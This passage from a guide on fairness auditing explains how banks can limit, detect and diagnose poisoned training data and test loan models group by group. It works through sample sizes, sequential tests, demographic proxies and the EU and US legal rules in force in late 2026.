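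Limits on how much data each supplier can contribute work best when they apply within each group. Suppose a bank collects 10,000 records, 2,000 of them from the smaller group, and accepts no more than 5% of the total from any supplier. One dishonest supplier could provide 500 records that all list the smaller group. That is a quarter of the group's data and could shift its measured approval rate by up to 25 percentage points. If the 5% limit applies within each group, the supplier can provide only 100 of these records and shift the rate by at most 5 points. If the bank measures fairness by equal opportunity, the limit should apply to each combination of group and outcome. The bank must also verify suppliers' identities, or one person could register under several names.

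Oversampling the smaller group from verified sources dilutes the false records that remain. If 500 of the group's 2,000 records are false, adding 2,000 verified ones reduces the false share from 25% to 12.5%. Duplicating the existing records would leave it at 25%. The new records should be a random sample of the group, and the bank should weight the data so that each group counts in proportion to its share of applicants.

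Random checks can then show how many false records are left. If a bank verifies 300 random records and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that α is below 1%. But if the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, only about 30 of the 300 records belong to it, and nearly 10% of the group's records could still be false. Verifying 300 records from the smaller group and finding none false would lower that limit to 1%.

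Such checks can't reveal records that someone has removed. To detect selective deletion, the bank needs a complete list of the loans each supplier issued and should verify a sample of those missing from the dataset.

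## Test the finished model group by group

Whatever a bank has done about its training data, it can test the finished model for unfairness by running it on cases for which it knows each person's group and the correct outcome. A buyer who never saw the training data can run the same test. Either should choose the fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of test cases before looking at any results. Otherwise, they could too easily settle on whichever measure makes the model look fairest.

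### Match the measure to the harm

A lender that worries about refusing people who would have repaid should test equal opportunity. So should a hospital that worries about missed diagnoses, where the "qualified" patients are those who are ill. Demographic parity suits decisions that have no correct outcome, such as who sees a job advertisement. It is also useful when the recorded outcomes are suspect. For example, if "good employees" are those a prejudiced manager rated well, an equal opportunity test reproduces the manager's prejudice.

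The choice can reverse the verdict. The table shows a different loan model on the 1,000 applicants from the first example.

| | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would not repay | Of these, approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 400 | 360 (90%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Smaller group | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The model approves half of each group, so it passes a demographic parity test with a gap of zero. But it refuses 40% of the smaller group's creditworthy members and only 10% of the larger group's, which is an equal opportunity gap of 0.30. It still approves half of the smaller group because it lends to 40 members who will default. Those loans may harm the borrowers too, and a bank that cares about this should also compare approval rates among unqualified people, as equalized odds does.

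### Keep the test data out of the supplier's reach

Developers usually hold back a random part of their dataset for testing. This helps them detect a model that has only memorised its training records, but it doesn't protect against poisoning, because a random split puts the same share of false records in both parts.

In the example where the adversary changed the recorded group of 186 people in 10,000, a bank that holds back a fifth of the data for testing would have about 37 of the altered records in its test set. Among people who repaid, the test set would show the model approving 140 of 163 in the smaller group and 720 of 837 in the larger. Both rates are 86%, so the test would show no gap when the true gap is 0.20. The measured gap can also be too large. In the example for Theorem 4, testing on held-out poisoned data would show a gap of about 0.185 for a classifier whose true gap is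 0.017. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

The test cases, their groups and their outcomes must therefore come from a source the supplier could not alter. If the bank suspects an insider, the people who prepared the training data shouldn't also prepare the test data. The obvious source is a random sample of the bank's own recent applicants, with each person's group confirmed independently.

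Outcomes are harder to obtain, because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Past customers are a biased test set for equal opportunity, since they exclude every creditworthy person the bank turned away. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse and wait to see who repays. This costs money and can take years. A bank that won't do it can still test demographic parity, but its figure for equal opportunity will depend on guesses about the people it refused.

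### How many people to test

Suppose the model approves 80% of qualified people in the larger group and 70% in the smaller. The bank wants a test that raises a false alarm for only 5% of fair models (the 5% level) and detects a gap of this size 80% of the time (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of qualified people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p0 − p1)²

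where p0 and p1 are the two approval rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With rates of 0.7 and 0.8, n = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

Finding those people can be the hard part. If qualified members of the smaller group make up 2% of applicants and those of the larger group 40%, a simple random sample of N applicants contains about 0.02N and 0.40N of them. The requirement becomes

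N = 7.85 × [0.21/0.02 + 0.16/0.40] / 0.01 ≈ 8,550

This sample would contain about 171 qualified people from the smaller group and 3,420 from the larger. Having so many from the larger group partly makes up for having few from the smaller. Getting at least 290 from each group would take 14,500 random applicants. If the bank can instead pick qualified people by group from records it trusts, it needs only 290 from each, or 580 in all.

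The required sample grows quickly as the gap shrinks. In this table the smaller group has the lower approval rate, and the last column again assumes qualified shares of 2% and 40%.

| Approval rates among qualified people | Needed in each group | Simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 | 1,125 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 2,430 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 8,550 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 30,700 |
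| 80% and 78% | 6,510 | 176,000 |

Few institutions could run the test in the last row, so a small equal opportunity gap in a small group will often go unproven.

Demographic parity takes less data to test than equal opportunity because every applicant counts toward it. If the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, about 4,000 random records are enough to detect a difference between approval rates of 50% and 40%. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) also found that equal opportunity audits needed considerably more data, in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*.

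An equal opportunity test can therefore detect less than a group's total size suggests. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an audit method for clinical risk models, bases the smallest detectable gap on the number of positive cases in the smallest group. In its simulations, tests with 8,000 people per group detected a 5-percentage-point gap only 73% of the time, and no subgroup in its benchmark was that large.

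An inconclusive test is easy to mistake for a pass. If qualified people from the smaller group make up 2% of a test set of 1,000 applicants, the set contains about 20 of them. If the model approves 14, the observed approval rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the rate in the larger group is 80%, these results are consistent with a gap of 32 points or no gap. The bank should publish the interval and the number of people along with the gap.

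### Small and overlapping groups

A model can treat women and older people acceptably on average and still fail older women, so an audit should include combinations of attributes. But two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands already make 40 combinations, some of which may have only a handful of members in the test data.

A group can be too small to provide convincing evidence of unfairness, however the model treats it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit from the overall refusal rate and the size of the group. For example, if a model refuses half of all applicants, the probability that it refuses all four members of a group by chance is 6.25%, which is above the 5% significance threshold. With five members, the probability falls to 3.1%. If the model refuses 80% of all applicants, a group needs at least 14 members before refusing all of them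 counts as evidence.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured the effect by planting the same 15-point gap in groups of different sizes. The test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed group as unresolved. The institution can then collect more data, merge similar groups, or adopt a protective rule that doesn't depend on statistical significance. However, merging groups can average away the harm the audit was meant to find.

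Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has an 87% chance of failing at least one. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps the overall risk at 5%, but raises the number of qualified people needed in each group from 290 to about 610. Naming a few combinations in advance and treating the rest as exploratory requires fewer people. The named combinations can be those where the harm would be serious or where an adversary might have a motive.

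An auditor who doesn't know which groups to check can use a method that searches for subgroups the model serves badly. *FairTree* (2026) tested two versions of this method on simulated data. With 500 records, one version was likely to find the problem even when the smaller group was only 20% of the sample, while the other was unlikely to find it whatever the group's size. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if the auditor knows which problems it could have detected. If the search does find a group, the bank should test that group again on fresh data, because a search through many groups will find some large gaps by chance.

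### Test again after retraining

An audit covers only the model version that the auditor tested. New training data can bring new false records, and even retraining on unpoisoned data can change a fairness gap, so the bank has to test each new version. But if it runs a separate test at the 5% level after each monthly retraining, a model that stays fair all year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking results as they arrive and stopping as soon as they look significant also makes false alarms more likely, because standard tests assume that the auditor chose the sample size beforehand.

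Sequential tests allow continuous checking. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one that works like a series of bets against the model's fairness. For equal opportunity, it goes as follows:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. In each round, the auditor bets part of the stake that the model will favour one group, and then looks at its decisions about one qualified person from each group.
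3. If both people get the same decision, the stake stays the same. If only the favoured group's member gets approval, the stake grows, and if only the other person does, it shrinks.
4. The auditor declares the model unfair if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the model is fair, the bets neither gain nor lose on average. The probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore test at the usual 5% significance level without fixing the sample size in advance.

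Suppose the model approves 90% of the larger group's qualified members and 70% of the smaller group's. An auditor compares them in pairs, one from each group, and always bets half of the stake on the larger group. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 in 27% of pairs and by 0.5 in 7%. It would typically reach 20 times its starting value after about 50 pairs, while a fixed-size test with 80% power needs about 59 people per group. This comparison slightly favors the betting test, because Chugg and colleagues' method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it as results come in. The betting test's advantage is greatest when the gap is much larger than the auditor expected, because the test then ends early.

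The method also works if the model or the population changes during the audit, or if the auditor deliberately samples some groups more often than others. Chugg and colleagues tested it on credit default, census and insurance data. After the bank retrains its model, however, an alarm may reflect the decisions of an older version, so the bank should also start a new test for the current version.

A stake that never reaches 20 doesn't prove that the model is fair. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a sequential test that can also end in a pass. At each step, the test compares how well the results fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap above it, and it stops when one fits much better. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the auditor often ran out of queries before the test reached a decision. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions reduced the number of queries in some audits,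 but helped little in these borderline cases. The stopping limits are practical settings that don't exactly guarantee the error rates, and a pass applies only to the pool of cases the auditor sampled from.

A determined adversary can also build some kinds of unfairness so that ordinary tests don't reveal them.

### When nobody recorded the group

Many institutions can't run these tests directly because they don't know who belongs to which group. Some avoid asking to protect privacy or to show that group membership played no part in a decision. The law bars others from asking. Even when an institution may ask, some people decline to answer, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

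A common substitute is to estimate group membership from other information. In the United States, analysts often combine a person's surname with their address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose group 0 makes up 20% of the population, 50% of the people with a certain surname, and 40% of the people in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname who lives there, the method compares two weights:

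- group 0: 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1
- group 1: 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375

The estimated probability of group 0 is 1/1.375, or 73%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. The auditor then either assigns each person to the more likely group or counts them partly in both.

Wrong group assignments distort the measured gap, and whether they widen or narrow it depends on who gets misassigned. The original loan example has 100 qualified people in the smaller group and 400 in the larger. Suppose the proxy puts 20 qualified people from each group into the wrong one.

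| Who gets misassigned | Measured rate, smaller group | Measured rate, larger group | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| A typical mix of approved and refused people | 74% | 89% | 15 points |
| Approved people from the smaller group, refused people from the larger | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| Refused people from the smaller group, approved people from the larger | 90% | 85% | 5 points in the smaller group's favour |

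If a proxy's errors in assigning people to groups are unrelated to the model's decisions, they always shrink the measured gap between groups, and the shrinkage is worst for small groups. For example, 10,000 applicants might include 200 qualified people from the smaller group and 4,000 from the larger. If the proxy recognises 80% of the qualified people in the smaller group and wrongly assigns 5% of those in the larger group to the smaller one, it would list 360 qualified people as members of the smaller group, of whom only 160 belong to it. A true gap of 20 points would then appear to be about 9.

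In lending, the proxy's errors are probably related to the decisions. A proxy based on address is most likely to identify people who live where their group is concentrated. If the model also uses the postcode and refuses more people from those areas, the proxy will identify refused members of the group more often than approved ones, and exaggerate the gap.

To correct for this, the bank needs a sample of people whose group it has confirmed, so that it can estimate the proxy's error rates separately for approved and refused applicants. Without such a sample, a proxy can justify a closer look but is weak evidence that a model is fair. A proxy does have one advantage against poisoning, which is that an adversary who falsified only the group entries in a dataset cannot affect estimates the bank makes from names and addresses.

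### What the law allows in late 2026

European Union law treats data about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for gaps between men and women is legally simpler.

The EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that provision, Article 10(5), and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use other AI systems and models. It permits such processing only where strictly necessary, and on six conditions:

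- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or can see the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
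- Its records explain why it needed this data.

The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor. The deletion rule may force the bank to collect the information again for a later audit. Article 4a gives the newly covered organisations permission but doesn't require them to test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

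Whether US lenders may ask which group an applicant belongs to depends on the type of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, lists exceptions that include a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* rule introduced that exception and kept the general ban for loans other than mortgages. For certain home loans, however, lenders must collect the information, as the CFPB (2017), the consumer credit regulator, explains. A bank can therefore test a mortgage model on recorded groups, but needs a self-test or a proxy to test a car loan model.

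Lenders are now under less legal pressure to test. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an overview of Regulation B, describes an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't recognise this kind of liability, a position that Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* calls a first in nearly 50 years. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The changes the CFPB lists don't affect the ban on asking or the self-test exception.

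Courts may yet overturn the rule. Two civil rights and community organisations sued on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a law centre that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that another suit was already under way. A separate rule will require covered lenders to collect demographic data for small-business loans from 1 January 2028, but the CFPB has narrowed its scope.

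Employment rules are moving in the same direction. On 8 December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). The Associated Press puts the number of affected companies in the tens of thousands (2026, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies*). The vote doesn't ban employers from keeping these records, but it removes one reason to keep them.

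The EEOC is also close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. If they were withdrawn, the rule would still work as a statistical benchmark, but employers could no longer cite the agency's endorsement of it.

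### A gap does not identify its cause

If an audit on independent data finds an equal opportunity gap of 0.20, the model may have learned it from past discrimination, from a shortage of records about the smaller group, or from falsified records. The bank needs evidence beyond the gap to tell these causes apart.

One clue to poisoning is a gap that appears in one test set but not in another. If the gap is 0.20 on independent data and zero on a split of the supplier's data, the two sources differ in a way that hides the problem. Inherited bias would often show up in both. But the supplier's customers may also differ from the bank's, so the next step is to verify individual records.

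Historical discrimination mostly leaves true records of unfair treatment, so it is a much less likely explanation for a record of an applicant who never existed. Wrong groups and outcomes can be honest mistakes, so their pattern matters. In the example of the 186 altered records, the adversary moved only people whom the classifier refuses. Careless errors among the smaller group's repayers would affect refused people about 30% of the time. If the bank checked ten wrong entries caused by random carelessness, the chance that all ten were refusals would be about six in a million. An honest but systematic fault, such as a form that misreads one kind of address, could still be responsible.

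The bank can also remove one supplier's records and retrain the model. As a comparison, it should separately remove the same number of records from other suppliers, matched by group and outcome, and repeat both tests with several random seeds. If the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.05 only when the suspect records are missing, those records cause most of the gap. That doesn't show intent, because the supplier may have provided accurate records of its own past discrimination. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model, such as from access logs, messages, payments or edit histories.

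It takes strong evidence to show that poisoning caused a gap between groups, because ordinary bias is common and there is no well-documented case of this kind of attack. If a bank thinks that attacks cause one in 100 such gaps, and then finds a clue that is ten times more likely under poisoning than under inherited bias, the probability of an attack rises only to about 9%.

Refused applicants suffer the same harm whatever the cause, so the bank shouldn't wait to find the cause before it corrects the model or stops using it. It should first save an unaltered copy of the training data, the model and the logs. In the EU, the bank must delete data held under Article 4a once the correction is complete, so it should finish any comparison that depends on that data before then.
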